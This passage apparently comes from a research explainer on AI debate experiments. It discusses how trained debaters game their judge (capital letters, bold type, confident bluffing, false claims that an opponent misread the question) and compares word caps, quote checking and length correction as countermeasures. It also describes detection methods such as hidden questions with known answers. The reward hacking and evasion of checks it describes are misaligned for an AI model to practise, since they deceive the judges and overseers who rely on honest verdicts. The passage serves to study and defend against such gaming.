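A regression can include other features that a program can count, as Arena's style control does. An experimenter could add counts of bold words and capital letters to adjust for the critic's style in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

But researchers can adjust only for features they have thought of. In that experiment, the team discovered the capitals and the bluffing by examining transcripts after the critic had learned to use them. A debater that loses its advantage from bold type may switch to confident assertions or jargon. Researchers also need enough debates to estimate each new term in the regression, and old debates are of little use if the debaters in them never used the trick.

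Some tricks cannot be detected by counting. For example, a critic can falsely claim that the proposer misread the question, and this looks much like a true claim. A regression that lowered the score of every critique containing such a claim would also affect honest critics. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to determine which claims were false, but the debate was supposed to do that.

Adjustment has one practical advantage over word limits. An experimenter who discovers a new trick after a tournament can add a variable for it to the regression and recalculate the ratings, whereas changing a word limit means holding the debates again. This advantage disappears if the debaters have already trained on the flawed reward, because recalculating their ratings won't undo what they have learned.

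### What the experimenter would notice

The methods differ in what a debater has to learn in order to game them and in the traces that this leaves:

| Method | What the debater must learn | What it can still exploit | What the experimenter can see | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word cap | Nothing about the cap beyond the limit in its prompt | Tone, formatting and short false claims | Overlong arguments, but not what replaced them | Debate training |
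| Quote checking | What the program checks | Misleading quotations and unquoted claims | Failed quotations | Debates, mostly with untrained debaters |
| Length correction in the reward | How length changes the corrected reward | Gaps in the formula and features it omits | Odd lengths, or a large gap between raw and corrected results | Inference from chatbots |
| Length correction after training | Nothing about the formula | Every weakness of the judge | Longer arguments, but not tricks that take no extra words | Inference from chatbots |

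A simple chart of argument lengths will show the cruder attacks on a length correction, such as a debater giving up after ten words or writing 200 more words than its opponent. It won't show that a debater has switched from padding to bluffing under a word limit, because the arguments are still the right length, and the debater's win rate will look healthy too.

Testing on new questions does not reliably reveal judge hacking either. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the reward from the judge was nearly as high on unseen problems as on training problems, while the reward from the answer key fell much more. When they trained on a fifth of the data, learning to persuade the judge again carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

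Changes in the judge's behaviour can be a sign of hacking. As the lone proposer learned to hack the judge, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. But with the weakened judge, assessments also got shorter in debates where its decisions remained fairly good, so length alone is not a reliable sign.

Checking the judge's verdicts against known answers is more reliable. Even if most training questions have no known answer, the experimenter can include some that have one and see whether the judge's verdicts on them are getting worse. These questions have to resemble the others, and the debaters must not be able to tell which they are. Otherwise, a debater could be honest on the easy, checkable questions and bluff on the rest.
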